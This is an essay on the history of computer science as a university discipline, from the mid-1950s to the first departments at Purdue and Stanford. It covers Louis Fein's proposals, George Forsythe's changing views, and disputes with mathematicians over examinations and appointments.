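# How computer science became a discipline separate from mathematics and engineering

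## What a university discipline is, and where computing stood in the mid-1950s

Computer science is the study of what a machine can compute, how much time and memory the work takes, and how to design programs and hardware that do it well. American universities began to create computer science departments in 1962, and dozens had one by the early 1970s. Until then, the people who did this work held posts as mathematicians, electrical engineers or technical staff, and many of their colleagues saw no reason to change that.

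Universities had computers well before they had computer science departments. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, traced 2,200 computer installations at 184 American universities. MIT and George Washington University had digital computers in 1951, and by 1969 every research-intensive university in the country had at least one. For much of that time, most professors did not think there was anything about computers to study. In June 1954 Kenneth Iverson, a former student in Harvard's computing group, told a conference in Detroit that universities "need no longer concern themselves with" research on computers for scientific work. He argued in *Graduate Instruction and Research* that the machine was mature and that a university that needed one could get one. Some of the people who later made the field thought much the same. In *George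 Forsythe and the Development of Computer Science* (1972), Donald Knuth recalled that as a graduate student in mathematics he had already written two compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions, but he considered programming a hobby and had no idea that it would one day be something to teach.

### What a department controls

A discipline is a field with its own departments, degrees, standards of good work and control over who gets hired. A subject can have talented people and plenty of money without being a discipline.

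A department decides which posts to fill and whom to put forward for them. It sets the requirements for its degrees and writes the qualifying examination that doctoral students must pass before going on to a dissertation. It has its own budget, so it can pay for assistants and equipment without asking another department. It also prepares the case when one of its members comes up for tenure, a permanent post granted after a review of the candidate's research. People from other fields take part in that review, so the department doesn't have the final word, but it has to explain to chemists and historians why the work is good. A programmer employed by a mathematics department had to hope that mathematicians would make that case.

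Purdue University in Indiana is an unusually clear example of what happens when a field lacks these powers. Its computer scientists had a department in name for several years before they had most of them. According to Rice and Rosen (2002), in *Computer Sciences at Purdue University 1962 to 2000*, the new department was part of a Division of Mathematical Sciences, which had one graduate committee and one system of qualifying examinations for everybody. Mathematicians had designed those examinations to eliminate students who showed no promise in mathematical research. Students of numerical analysis, which studies methods for computing approximate answers to mathematical problems and the errors in those answers, could manage. But students in systems research, who designed and studied working software such as compilers and operating systems, had to become expert in mathematics far from their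 intended work, and a number of promising ones gave up on the doctorate.

The dates fit this account. Purdue awarded its first two doctorates in computer science in 1966, both to students advised by numerical analysts. It awarded the first in programming systems in 1969, the year the department got a fully separate budget. The examination was not the only obstacle, though. Systems research had no textbooks or standard journals at the time, and most of it was done in industry, so even a sympathetic examiner would have struggled to say what a student ought to know. The mathematicians thought that nobody should leave a mathematical division with a doctorate without having mastered important parts of mathematics. That was a sensible rule for mathematicians, but nobody had the authority to set a different one for systems students.

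### Boundary work

Fields get such authority partly by arguing for it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) called this kind of argument "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Philosophers had long tried to say what distinguishes science from everything else. Gieryn instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice, and what they gain by it. In boundary work, scientists attribute selected characteristics to science's methods, values or practitioners to create a social boundary that leaves some other activity outside science.

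Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century. Tyndall wanted science to have money, posts and a place in education, and two groups were obstacles. The churches had authority over how people explained nature and much power over what schools and universities taught. Engineers and mechanics had built the steam engines and telegraphs, apparently without much help from scientists, which made it hard to argue that the nation needed to pay for research.

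So Tyndall described science in two ways. When he contrasted it with religion, he described it as practical and empirical, because it produced useful knowledge and checked its theories against observation. When he contrasted it with mechanics, he described it as theoretical and pure, and he answered a question about its use by asking what use the *Iliad* was. He said that a brewer had learned from long experience the conditions of success but not the reasons for it, which only a scientist could supply.

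The two descriptions are in tension, and Gieryn explains why Tyndall needed both. If science was worth having only for its industrial profits, the government could tell industrialists to pay for it, and William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often made that argument. Appealing to culture let Tyndall counter it. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Science is both practical and pure, and Tyndall emphasized whichever side suited the occasion. It is harder to tell how much the campaign achieved. Public money for civil research had reached £2 million a year by 1914, but Tyndall had died two decades earlier.

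Gieryn expects boundary work wherever a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, shut out rivals, or keep outsiders from controlling its work. He also expects it between disciplines, and quotes the historian Robert Kohler, who called them "political institutions" that mark out academic territory and structure claims on resources. Anyone who wanted a separate discipline of computing would be in something like Tyndall's position, between the established fields of mathematics and engineering. Stressing the working machine would distinguish computing from mathematics but make it look like engineering, while stressing the theory would make it look like mathematics again.

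In 1955 hardly anybody was trying to make computing a separate discipline. People who worked on it held posts across three parts of the university. They could meet through the Association for Computing Machinery, founded in 1947, but they did not yet have much of a shared aim.

### Mathematicians, machine builders and service staff

Numerical analysts worked in mathematics departments. George Forsythe, who later led the campaign for computer science at Stanford, was teaching mathematics and numerical analysis at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the mid-1950s. He had a broad idea of numerical analysis, which according to Knuth included combinatorial algorithms, which search or count arrangements of objects, and automatic programming, which meant getting the computer to do part of the work of writing programs. As late as 1959 Forsythe thought that undergraduates needed only one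 new course, an introduction to programming, and that the rest of computing could go into their existing mathematics courses. Numerical analysts were not entirely at ease among mathematicians, though, and Forsythe later joked that they had spent those years as "queer people in mathematics departments", meaning odd.

Most of the people who built computers were electrical engineers. Until IBM brought out a cheaper model in the mid-1950s, universities could buy very little and mostly built their own machines. Knuth credits engineering departments at Pennsylvania, MIT and Illinois with a head start for this reason. The University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, where the wartime ENIAC computer was built, ran a six-week course on computer design in the summer of 1946, sponsored by the Navy and the Army. But the engineering departments' lead was not secure. According to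 the website History of Computer Communications, Pennsylvania dismissed ENIAC's two chief designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, in 1946 because they wanted to commercialise their work, and they started a company. Once companies sold good machines, engineering schools had less reason to build their own.

Universities also had computing centres, which ran a shared computer for users from all departments. They existed because no single department could justify the expense of its own machine. A UNIVAC I, the computer that Eckert and Mauchly's venture led to, cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 dollars. Slightly over half of the installations that Aldighieri and Malpassi counted were in shared centres, and the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of university science, encouraged sharing by paying only for machines that the whole campus could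 use. Ohio State University (1969) traces its centre to a few pieces of punched-card equipment that a low-temperature physics project acquired in 1947. Michigan set up its centre in 1959 to offer computing power to any student or professor who could show a need for it, and University of Michigan's *A Brief History of the Computing Center* reports that 60 courses were using the machine by 1960. The centres succeeded as a service, but a centre could serve its users well without offering a degree or having any doctoral students.

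Harvard was the great exception because of Howard Aiken, a physicist by training who persuaded IBM to build the Mark I, a 51-foot electromechanical calculator that began operating in 1944. The physics department had been unenthusiastic about the plan. Its chairman passed on a technician's question about why anyone would build such a thing when the laboratory already had a calculating machine that nobody used. The unused machine was a set of wheels from Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century Difference Engine, according to Invention & Technology's *Father Of The Computer Age*. Still, the physicists voted to lend Aiken a basement room on condition that he return it after the war, which he never did.

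Aiken won tenure as a professor of applied mathematics and built a graduate programme in which he supervised fifteen doctorates. IEEE Computer Society's *Howard Hathaway Aiken* attributes this to his success and his ability to find outside money. It was therefore possible to achieve a lot without a department, given a famous machine and someone with Aiken's temperament, but few other campuses had either.

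### IBM's free computers

The cheaper model was the IBM 650, which stored data on a spinning magnetic drum. IBM announced it in 1953 and delivered the first in December 1954. Customers could rent one for less than $4,000 a month. IBM had forecast 50 sales but produced nearly 2,000 machines, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 650 System*. The 650 was the first computer on campus at 27% of the universities in the Aldighieri and Malpassi sample.

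Many of the universities paid less than the full price, and some paid nothing. In Knuth's account, computing courses got started largely because IBM donated about 100 "free" computers during the 1950s, on condition that the universities teach programming. Knuth introduced this story with the word "apparently" and put "free" in quotation marks. IBM's company history tells the same story by quoting Knuth, so he is the only source for it. Aldighieri and Malpassi name just eight universities that got computers as gifts from manufacturers, and at least one of those gifts, a UNIVAC for the University of Chicago, came from IBM's rival Remington Rand. Perhaps Knuth's 100 included smaller colleges, or machines that IBM supplied at a steep discount. Clemson University's *College and University Computers in the Southeast US, 1955-1961* notes that educational discounts were usual in that region, for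 both rentals and purchases. The condition matters more than the exact number, because it put programming into the timetable at places where no professor had asked for it.

*Programming the IBM 650 Magnetic Drum Computer and Data Processing Machine* (Andree, 1958) gives a good idea of what students learned in such courses. These teaching notes were used in courses lasting from one week to a semester. Students wrote programs from the start and could produce simple ones after about six sessions. The stated aim was to teach beginners enough to use IBM's own manuals.

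That gave universities machine time, some teachers, and a growing number of students keen on computing, which Knuth called a "foot in the academic door", but no professorships, degrees, or research questions in computing. A mathematician or engineer could teach the course, satisfy the donor, and go back to other work. This arrangement may even have weakened the later case for a discipline. Rice and Rosen, in *History of the Department*, complain that well into the 1970s many scientists and engineers knew computing only from a little Fortran programming and assumed there was nothing more to it.

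### The case for leaving computing where it was

It is easy to make the sceptics of 1955 look foolish. They had a decent case.

Many mathematicians regarded programming as a technique. They thought the hard part of a calculation was finding a method that converges on the right answer and proving how large the error can be. Turning the method into instructions was, in their view, a skill that a bright student could learn in a few weeks, and Andree's notes somewhat support this. Numerical analysis and the logic behind the theory of what machines can compute already belonged to mathematics, so mathematicians could fairly ask what a new department would have left to teach. Some snobbery was involved too. Much of programming is design, and Forsythe observed in the 1960s that design looks like "a second-rate intellectual activity" to a modern mathematician.

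Most computer users would have called the computer a tool. Aldighieri and Malpassi had a language model sort early papers that used or mentioned computers, and found that 62.7% used the computer as a tool, while 2.6% treated it as an object of study and another 5.5% were about hardware or software. The fields that adopted computers most were the ones that had relied most on hand calculation before 1945. A professor of crystallography who saw the computer as a very fast calculator was right about its use in crystallography. These figures can't settle whether a discipline of computing was possible, because a small share of papers about computers themselves is also what one would expect before such a discipline existed.

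Many engineers saw the computer as one more electronic device. Electrical engineering already covered circuits, and new devices built from them did not each get their own department. A blunt version of this objection came much later, according to Harvard Magazine's *Computer science at Harvard in the 1960s and 1970s*. In about 1978, a junior professor at Harvard proposed an undergraduate degree in computer science, and a senior mechanical engineer replied that the university had never offered one in automotive science.

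The comparison with cars works if the only things worth knowing about a computer are how to build and operate one. Iverson had already encountered this view in 1954. He said some people believed that the existing scientific computer would suit nearly every application, and that the only remaining task was to train a large number of programmers. Iverson accepted that they might be right, but nobody could know without investigating, and the investigators would need far more education than programmers received. Businesses wanted computers for payrolls and stock control, and others hoped to use them to translate languages. Neither the experts in those jobs nor the engineers understood both the jobs and the machines.

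In response, Harvard planned to start a one-year master's degree in data processing within the year. It consisted of eight half-courses, including accounting, statistics, operations research and electronic circuits, with teachers from applied science, economics and the business school. Most of the material came from existing fields, but one half-course covered how to represent, access and sort information on any subject. Any general principles found there would not obviously belong to either mathematics or engineering. Iverson was still waiting for such principles "to emerge", at least for business uses, and expected each application to be a separate problem until they did.

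A few people were more confident. Knuth names Forsythe, Alan Perlis, Richard Hamming and Louis Fein, though Forsythe took some years to become convinced. In 1957 Fein advised Stanford to open a graduate school of computer science.

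## The first proposals for a separate field, 1957 to 1962

Fein was a consultant, not a professor, and had joined the Stanford Research Institute, an applied research centre attached to the university, in 1955. According to Stanford's library catalogue, Albert Bowker, the head of the statistics department, asked him for the report that became *Study and Evaluation of the Status of University Programs* (1957). SNAC's *Oral history interview with Louis Fein* (1979), an archive's summary of Fein's recollections, also names Frederick Terman, an electrical engineer who was then Stanford's provost, as a sponsor. Bowker and Terman wanted a curriculum in computation, and Fein studied universities across the country before making his recommendations.

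He presented his findings at a conference in San Francisco in March 1959, and the Institute of Radio Engineers published his paper in the *Proceedings of the Western Joint Computer Conference* (1959). The ACM's journal also published it, as *The role of the University in computers, data processing, and related fields*.

### What Fein found

Fein estimated that 150 universities and colleges were doing something with computers, and that very few had decided what they were trying to do. Usually one man with a strong interest had started teaching a course in whatever department he was in. More courses followed as demand grew, then some equipment, then a computing centre or an institute. Some of the teachers had ten years' experience and some were novices. Industry and government paid better and often had better machines, so the people best qualified to teach had good reasons to work there instead.

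Fein's account from the time backs up Knuth's story about IBM's free computers. He reported that IBM had "presented" 650s to more than 50 universities, on condition that they teach a couple of courses in data processing and numerical analysis. That is about half of Knuth's figure, but Fein was writing in early 1959 and counting only one model. IBM had also placed larger machines at UCLA and MIT, and at least four other manufacturers had contributed computers. Fein also mentioned cut-rate prices, which supports the guess that many of the machines were discounted rather than given away.

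He thought IBM had done many universities a favour, since they might otherwise have had no programme. But he called the scramble for a 650 "a disgrace in some cases". Universities had hastily made up course titles to satisfy IBM, and had picked teachers who had room in their timetables. Most had chosen their equipment on price alone, sometimes against the wishes of their own selection committees. Some then sold machine time to outside contractors to pay the bills, which usually left their own researchers and students with the second shift.

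The courses ranged from circuit design to game theory and business forecasting, but Fein noticed that none covered a theory of computers, of programming or of applications. Nobody could teach these theories because nobody had created them. Fein held that creating them was the job of university people, though a sceptic could fairly have replied that a new field should wait until there was something to teach. Even the better-organised programmes, such as those in Pennsylvania's engineering school and UCLA's business school, taught computing as a tool for one profession.

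### A school on the Harvard model

The graduate school that Fein recommended to Stanford was a more ambitious plan than a department. According to Knuth, it was to be analogous to the Harvard Business School. In the 1959 paper, Fein quoted at length from the address that the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave at the dedication of Harvard's school in 1927. Whitehead said that universities had never restricted themselves to abstract learning, which answered the objection that computing was too practical for a university. He also admitted that the business curriculum was still experimental, so Stanford had a precedent for opening a school of computing before anyone had settled what to teach in it.

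A professional school could also train practitioners and scholars side by side. Fein wanted universities to train both, and to carry out exploratory research that would turn some of the new fields into disciplines. He counted a field among the "computer sciences" if its workers used the computer as an aid, if it supplied models for designing or programming computers, or if it studied things organised somewhat like a computer. These criteria included operations research (the mathematical study of how to run organisations), econometrics and parts of neurophysiology. Almost any science would qualify today, because almost every scientist uses a computer.

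Fein admitted that the boundary was provisional. He expected some of these fields to merge and grow into disciplines, and universities to abandon others. Nobody could yet tell which, so he thought scholars should take an interest in all of them. To judge the candidates he listed six characteristics of established disciplines such as mathematics:

- The field has an agreed terminology.
- Its workers do intellectual work that is not routine.
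- Someone has sometimes reduced it to axioms.
- Its problems regenerate themselves, so that solving some of them raises others.
- It has a body of literature, with textbooks and journals.
- Universities devote courses to it, and sometimes departments or whole schools.

Fein claimed that most aspects of computing already met these specifications or might do so within ten years. The list describes mathematics reasonably well, but it is a weak test of whether to found a new department. The last item is circular, since a field can't have departments until somebody decides that it deserves them. The list also covers a discipline's knowledge better than its control over its own affairs. A field could meet all six specifications and still depend on another department for its posts and examinations, as Purdue's systems researchers would soon discover.

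The summary of Fein's 1979 interview mentions difficulty in establishing computer science's autonomy from engineering programmes, but does not mention mathematicians. That fits his proposal, because an independent school would have taken computer design away from the engineers. The timing was also against him. Forsythe had arrived at Stanford in September 1957 as a professor of mathematics, with the understanding that he would develop computing there. Fein dated his report October 1957, so the university had taken a cheaper first step before it could read his case for a school.

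Forsythe's widow remembered a much calmer process. In *An Interview with Alexandra Forsythe* (McCorduck, 1979), she said that nobody worried at first about the choice between a division and a department, because there was practically nothing to put in one. She recalled no battles with the mathematicians. Her husband dealt mostly with Bowker, who supported him, and had little contact with Terman. Both accounts date from more than twenty years after the events, and hers is second-hand, but they are compatible, because Fein had asked for independence straight away, while Forsythe hadn't asked for it yet and in 1957 did not think it necessary.

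### Forsythe changes his mind

Forsythe's plan, published in 1959, included only one programming course because he thought students would hardly need separate training in computing if every mathematics course used the computer. He listed more than 50 ways to add computing to existing mathematics courses, and argued that using a computer forces the precision of thought that mathematics teachers claim to instil. He also knew that employers were hiring most mathematics majors straight out of college to work with computers, so changing the mathematics degree would reach the people who needed to learn computing.

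Forsythe's own work already fitted awkwardly under numerical analysis. In Los Angeles he had used the SWAC, a government-built computer with 256 words of main memory, to tabulate all the semigroups on four elements. A semigroup is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, where (*ab*)*c* always equals *a*(*bc*). With four elements the rule is a table of 16 entries, each of which can take four values, so the task is to find which of the 4<sup>16</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible tables satisfy this equation. The task involves no approximation, and it counted as numerical analysis only under Forsythe's unusually broad idea of the field.

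By 1961 he had stopped using the term so broadly. In an article for engineering teachers, he instead used "computer sciences" to cover the theory of programming, numerical analysis, data processing and the design of computer systems. He went further in a lecture at Brown University during the 1961–62 academic year, saying that strings of binary digits in a machine can simulate many kinds of things, "of which numbers are just one kind". His other examples included cars on a freeway, musical notes, Russian words and chess pieces.

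Chess illustrates what he meant. Each square has thirteen possible states, since it is either empty or holds one of six white or six black kinds of piece. Four binary digits have sixteen combinations, so four are enough for each square and 256 for the whole board. To move a knight, a program copies its four digits to another square's place in memory and writes the code for "empty" where the knight had been. A numerical analyst's usual questions about convergence and error don't apply to this work. It raises questions such as how to arrange the board in memory so that the program can find legal moves quickly, which also come up in storing a dictionary or a map of a road network.

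Forsythe thought people saw computers as number machines only because mathematical analysis had been so successful in studying models of the world. The structure of computing was much the same whether the user was designing a bridge or composing music, and he took this as evidence of "a coherent body of technique", which he called computer science. He argued that universities needed departments, curricula, research and degree programmes because talented people were extremely scarce. He listed ten subjects, including numerical analysis, in which the new department would eventually have experts.

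The argument works well against placing computing under numerical analysis but less well against placing it under mathematics, because algebraists and logicians had long reasoned about things other than numbers, and the semigroup problem was a problem in algebra. Forsythe also needed to claim that the techniques for handling all these strings of digits belong together and that mathematicians were not going to study them. In 1961 he could only partly support this claim. He conceded that the field's structure was "still nebulous" and that the theory of programming, which would have unified the field, was the least understood of the four parts. Fein had reported much the same gap two years earlier.

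Forsythe's practical reason was stronger. He and his colleague John Herriot wanted to hire people in programming and artificial intelligence, which mathematicians did not consider mathematics. Forsythe had worked in the mathematics department at UCLA, which had absorbed his research group without much enthusiasm and, his widow thought, was never really sympathetic to applied mathematicians. At Stanford, relations with the mathematicians were friendly, but when there was a post to fill, John McCarthy, who worked on artificial intelligence, was not their first choice. Forsythe wanted him because he represented a part of computing that was not mathematical. A history column in Communications of the ACM counts artificial intelligence as a key component in the emergence of computer science as an academic discipline, and McCarthy's appointment is a small example of how it could contribute.

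### What to call it

Fein used both "computer sciences" and "computer science" in print in 1959, so History of Information's *George Forsythe Coins the Term "Computer Science"* is wrong to credit the name to Forsythe's 1961 article. Knuth says only that the term was already coming into use and that Forsythe's influence helped it prevail.

In the early 1960s, "computer science" was only one of several names in use. Graduate programmes were called Systems and Communication Sciences at Carnegie in Pittsburgh, Communication Science at Michigan, Computer and Information Sciences at Pennsylvania, and Digital Systems at Princeton, where the programme was in electrical engineering. People cared about the name partly because it affected whom they would hire. A group in digital systems would naturally look for engineers who designed circuits, while one in computer science could also take people who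 wrote compilers or proved theorems about programs.

"Communication" and "information" suggested a wider subject in which the computer was one example among several. Fein quoted the September 1957 editorial policy of the journal *Information and Control*, which gives an idea of how wide. Its editors invited papers on the theories of communication, computers and automatic control, on the analysis of language, and on control systems with links inside or between living organisms. A field this broad could have included linguists and biologists. Its subject would not have depended on a particular machine, which would have been an advantage if critics asked why a machine should have a science. But somebody who had spent years building a compiler might have been marginal in it.

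Fein's own proposal was the broadest. In a 1961 *American Scientist* article that imagined a university in 1975, he proposed the word "synnoetics", from Greek roots meaning "together" and "mind", for the science of systems made up of people, machines and other organisms whose combined mental power exceeds that of their parts. The field would treat the computer as a partner in thinking, and psychology and management would belong in it as much as programming. It would have had to take subjects from a great many departments, and the word did not catch on.

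Forsythe was less attached to the name "computer science" than his reputation suggests. In January 1964 he told his dean, with evident pleasure, that Wisconsin was "even calling it Computer Science at last". But the next year, as president of the ACM, he backed a proposal to rename the organization the Association for Computing and Information Sciences. Members voted for the change by 3,794 to 2,203, about 63%, but it failed because it needed two thirds. Knuth voted against it. In 1967 three Carnegie professors still had to defend the name "computer science" in a letter to *Science*.

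### Where to put it

A university could take computing seriously in 1962 without accepting Forsythe's conclusion. The easiest course was to leave the teaching spread across the departments that used computers. A statistician who taught forecasting by computer knew about forecasting, while a new unit might have taught only the same methods, with less understanding of the problems. Forsythe himself had held a similar position in 1959. This arrangement cost little and committed the university to nothing, but it left nobody responsible for the theory of programming. Fein's survey is also decent evidence that courses that developed this way rarely fitted together.

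An interdepartmental programme partly solved that problem. Professors from several departments could agree on a set of courses and supervise doctorates while keeping their existing posts, so a university could try out the subject and drop it if it failed. Pennsylvania's graduate group, founded in 1959, was somewhat similar, although it was housed in a single department, electrical engineering. According to Communications of the ACM, its first doctoral student finished in December 1965, and it had become a department by 1972. But an interdepartmental programme still relied on the participating departments for posts and tenure.

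In 1961 Stanford set up a computing division inside its mathematics department, which gave computing people some say over their own courses and recruitment. Forsythe was at first almost the only person in the field at Stanford and, according to his widow, was not eager to set up on his own. A tiny department would have had to find its own administrators and defend its own standards, whereas a division could rely on the mathematicians' reputation. A division still needed goodwill to be free of the mathematicians' requirements, and Stanford's seems to have had it.

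The argument for a full department was that it settled the question of control, but universities find it hard to close departments, and nobody knew how long this subject would last. Forsythe gave his best answer to that objection in a 1970 memorandum. Even if computer science turned out to be finished and fairly static by 1985, he wrote, universities would have been right to create departments for it in the 1960s, because he did not see how else they could have got the research going. He deplored the departmental structure of universities and would have preferred task forces that could form around new disciplines as they arose, but universities did not work like that. His argument for departments is more modest than the one about binary digits, and harder to refute, because it does not require computing to be a permanent or fundamental branch of knowledge.

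Fein also compared computer science to mathematics and library science, which are disciplines in their own right but also serve every other field. The new department would teach the subject for its own sake, while other departments would go on teaching computing as a tool. This made the proposal easier for them to accept, because a chemist, for example, could still run a programming course for chemists.

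Many universities moved slowly. The University of Maryland made computing a formal discipline in February 1962 but did not start a department until July 1973. Fein kept campaigning, and in 1962 he spoke about computer science departments to the International Federation for Information Processing, a new umbrella body for national computing societies. He later recalled that many institutions in America and Europe had accepted his plans. His influence is hard to judge, since Forsythe and others were making similar proposals. Purdue, one of the universities he had been in contact with, opened its department in 1962.

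## The first departments at Purdue, Stanford and Carnegie

Purdue got its computer science department largely because of a quarrel that had little to do with computers. According to Rice and Rosen, the university's mathematicians were in serious conflict from 1956 to 1961 with their dean, William Ayres, whose school included the sciences, education and the humanities. In 1959 the head of mathematics, Carl Kossack, asked Purdue's president, Frederick Hovde, to move mathematics out of that school and into its own division with several departments. Kossack also wanted a long-range plan for bringing computing into the university's courses, but he left soon afterwards because of the conflict with Ayres.

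People outside mathematics were working on a different plan. Purdue had set up a committee on computing in 1959, and that November the head of aeronautical engineering, Harold DeGroff, recommended a computer laboratory that would concentrate on graduate work, with at least five professors and eight to ten instructors. The committee estimated that the staff would cost $100,000 a year. On 28 March 1961, after more than a year of further discussion, it proposed to Hovde a centre that would run the university's research computing and teach the subject, with a graduate programme.

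In response to the quarrel, Hovde moved the mathematicians into the School of Engineering early in 1961, greatly increased their budget and renamed them the Division of Mathematical Sciences. Three days after the committee reported, the director of Purdue's statistical and computing laboratory suggested splitting the division into mathematics, statistics, computer sciences and mathematics education. Felix Haas, who came from Wayne State University that summer to run the division, dropped mathematics education and kept the other three, along with a centre to provide computing services.

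Rice and Rosen could not establish how far the committee or the laboratory director influenced Haas. He remembered settling the matter with Hovde and the dean of engineering, probably before he had officially started, and said that responsibility for computing made the job more attractive. Rice and Rosen do think the turmoil made it easier to create a new department. Hovde was already redrawing the boundaries, so nobody had to defend the existing ones against computing. The mathematicians' larger budget probably helped too, because it gave them less reason to worry about what a small new department would cost them.

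Haas recruited Samuel Conte, a former colleague from Wayne State who was managing programming and analysis at the Aerospace Corporation, to head the department. Purdue's trustees approved the new structure on 24 October 1962 and backdated it to 1 October.

### A department without its own examination

Conte chaired the department and also directed the computing centre. The centre took much of his energy because Purdue's computing services were not good enough for a major research university. He started with three young professors who were already on campus. Two had stayed on after their Purdue doctorates, in electrical engineering and mathematics, to work in the centre. His first recruit from outside was Saul Rosen, who had worked on software for two computer manufacturers. Rosen had asked him about consulting work on the West Coast, and Conte suggested that he come to Indiana instead.

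The department had its own personnel committee and largely controlled its master's degree, which was meant to train people for industry. Students took ten courses of their choice, including at least one each in numerical analysis, systems and theory. The first three students finished in the spring of 1964, and the department awarded its hundredth master's degree in 1968.

The doctorate was different because the whole division shared the qualifying examinations that had put off promising systems students. Even the applied mathematics examination had little to do with what a compiler designer needed to know. Students considered the preparation very difficult and a waste of time. Numerical analysts had an easier time. All the senior computing professors also held appointments in mathematics, and several supervised mathematics students. Purdue did not label its doctorates by department, so Rice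 and Rosen sometimes found it hard to decide afterwards which field a graduate had belonged to.

Karl Usow, who worked with Rice, and Kenneth Brown, who worked with Conte, were the two students who finished in 1966. Five more finished in 1967. The first students in programming systems, Larry Axsom and Edouard Desautels, did not finish until 1969. Both were students of Rosen, who had been at Purdue since early 1963. Rice, by contrast, arrived in 1964 and had a graduate within two years.

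Rosen was not a neutral witness to his own students' difficulties, and the examinations can't explain the whole delay. Four of the professors Purdue hired in the department's first five years were numerical analysts. John Steele, who joined in 1963 to work on programming systems, spent most of his time in the computing centre and rarely taught. Fewer systems students would have finished under any examination, because there were fewer people to supervise them. The examinations and the shortage of supervisors may have made each other worse, though, since it made sense to hire professors who could supervise mathematicians as long as doctoral students had to qualify in mathematics.

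The department gained its independence in stages. In 1967 it moved from cramped rooms into a new building and won approval for a bachelor's degree, which served as a test bed for the ACM's model degree. In 1968 Rosen took over the computing centre from Conte, which separated the service from the department. The budgets separated in 1969. Rice and Rosen thought the shared arrangement had suited two departments as small as computer sciences and statistics, and they credited Haas with the skill to make it work, although it was a continual source of friction.

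### A division inside mathematics

Stanford took the opposite course. Forsythe spent more than three years building up a group before he had a department to put it in.

Stanford had owned a computer since 1953, and when its mathematicians looked for someone to lead work in numerical mathematics, George Forsythe was their unanimous choice, according to the memorial resolution in the Online Archive of California's *George and Alexandra Forsythe papers*. Sources disagree about when Stanford gave him a Computer Science Division. IT History Society's *Albert Hosmer Bowker* gives 1963. But in December 1961, *BALGOL at Stanford* (Forest, 1961), an article in the trade magazine *Datamation*, already called Forsythe the division's director. Knuth and the memorial resolution also give 1961, so 1963 is almost certainly a mistake.

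Albert Bowker was a useful ally for computer science before it had its own department. As assistant to the provost, he had developed interdepartmental programmes, including one in scientific computation. He became a dean in 1958, according to the IT History Society. McCorduck, who had read Forsythe's papers, described a time when Forsythe was so short of money that he wanted to sell more of the computer's time to companies. Bowker told him that a university should not be in that business and that they would find the money somehow. Bowker left in 1963 to run the City University of New York, before the department opened.

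Gene Golub, a numerical analyst, joined the division at Stanford in the summer of 1962. He recalled in *An Interview with Gene Golub* (McCorduck, 1979) that his employer, a space technology laboratory, had sent him to recruit staff, and he came back with three job offers for himself. At Stanford he rarely saw the mathematicians, who worked in a different building. They invited him to a lunch where everyone had to stand up and say something about themselves, and he didn't think they had invited him to anything else.

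Golub suspected that Forsythe had offended some of the mathematicians by promoting the computer around campus, since mathematicians seldom promoted their own interests that way. Appointments caused more serious trouble. John McCarthy had worked at Stanford as a pure mathematician before leaving for MIT. When Forsythe tried to bring him back, the mathematicians thought his mathematics was below their department's standard, though Golub thought some of it quite good. Their test was reasonable for a mathematician, but Forsythe wanted McCarthy for his work on artificial intelligence. Golub believed that this gave Forsythe a great incentive to get a department that could make its own appointments.

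McCorduck thought the mathematics department looked "rather hostile" in Forsythe's papers. Golub did not go that far, and Forsythe's widow remembered no battles. All three may have been right about different things. The mathematicians knew how to judge a numerical analyst and had gladly chosen one in 1957. They were less comfortable with people whose work they could not judge. Golub did not think they had much sympathy for specialists in programming languages, but he said they were very pleased to be associated with Knuth, who also did combinatorial mathematics.

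### Forsythe's letters

Knuth illustrated the work of building a department by going through Forsythe's correspondence for January and February 1964, a period he said he had picked at random. Forsythe, John Herriot and McCarthy were then the division's three regular professors. The division also had an instructor and two visiting assistant professors, Golub and Niklaus Wirth, for whom Forsythe was arranging regular posts.

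Forsythe wrote 195 letters in those 60 days, and many were two pages or longer. The largest group, 48 letters, was about recruiting. Two of them went to Knuth, who suspected that every computer scientist in America had heard from Stanford at least twice in the early 1960s. Forsythe also wrote 36 letters advising outside groups on policy and 35 to graduate students. Only 11 were about his research interests.

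In one of the January letters, written while his division was still part of a mathematics department, he said that computer science would probably diverge further and further from mathematics. He was looking for people with strong mathematical backgrounds who were prepared to follow computer science in that direction.

Another 43 letters were about algorithms. Forsythe had just become editor of the algorithms section of *Communications of the ACM*, and the section received about 180 submissions a year. He checked programs by punching them onto cards from the printer's proofs and running them. He complained that a referee had passed a program in poor style, in which one instruction made the computer jump to the next line. He also wanted each algorithm to save a programmer at least an hour's thought.

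Refereeing and publishing short programs took a lot of work, but it helped with the problem of standards. A programmer's best work was often a program, and a tenure committee of chemists and historians could not tell a good one from a bad one. If an expert had refereed the program and a journal had printed it, the committee could judge it on familiar grounds. Forsythe said openly in 1966 that publishing a useful algorithm was "an important piece of scholarship".

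Golub called Forsythe a deep scholar but "not someone with original ideas at all", though he said Forsythe could point people towards good problems. After a lecture on the pseudo-inverse, which is a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that doesn't have one, Forsythe asked whether somebody would please work out how to compute it. Golub later did, and it became one of his best-known pieces of work, though he wasn't sure that Forsythe's remark had prompted it. He thought Forsythe had influenced the department mainly through the people he hired, including McCarthy, Knuth and Robert Floyd.

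### Paying for the computer

Forsythe also directed Stanford's computation centre from 1961 to 1965. Golub recalled that Forsythe enforced one golden rule, that computing should be done in only one place on campus. For a time the university backed him with a regulation requiring money spent on computing to go towards the shared machine. One large computer could offer everybody more storage than several small ones, and the arrangement also allowed Forsythe to raise money from every department that needed to do calculations.

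This was still not enough, and the centre sold the night shift on its Burroughs computer to a San Jose bank, which used it to update checking accounts. Forsythe's widow recalled that in the first weeks the bank's programs had so many bugs that the bank couldn't get off the machine in the morning. On 30 November 1964, a month before the new department opened, Forsythe wrote himself a note saying that he was tempted to resign as director because Stanford wanted "too much for too little". In a memo dated the same day, he predicted that the university would spend more on computing than on buildings over the next five years. An administrator partly disputed this, since Stanford had just spent $25 million on buildings in five years.

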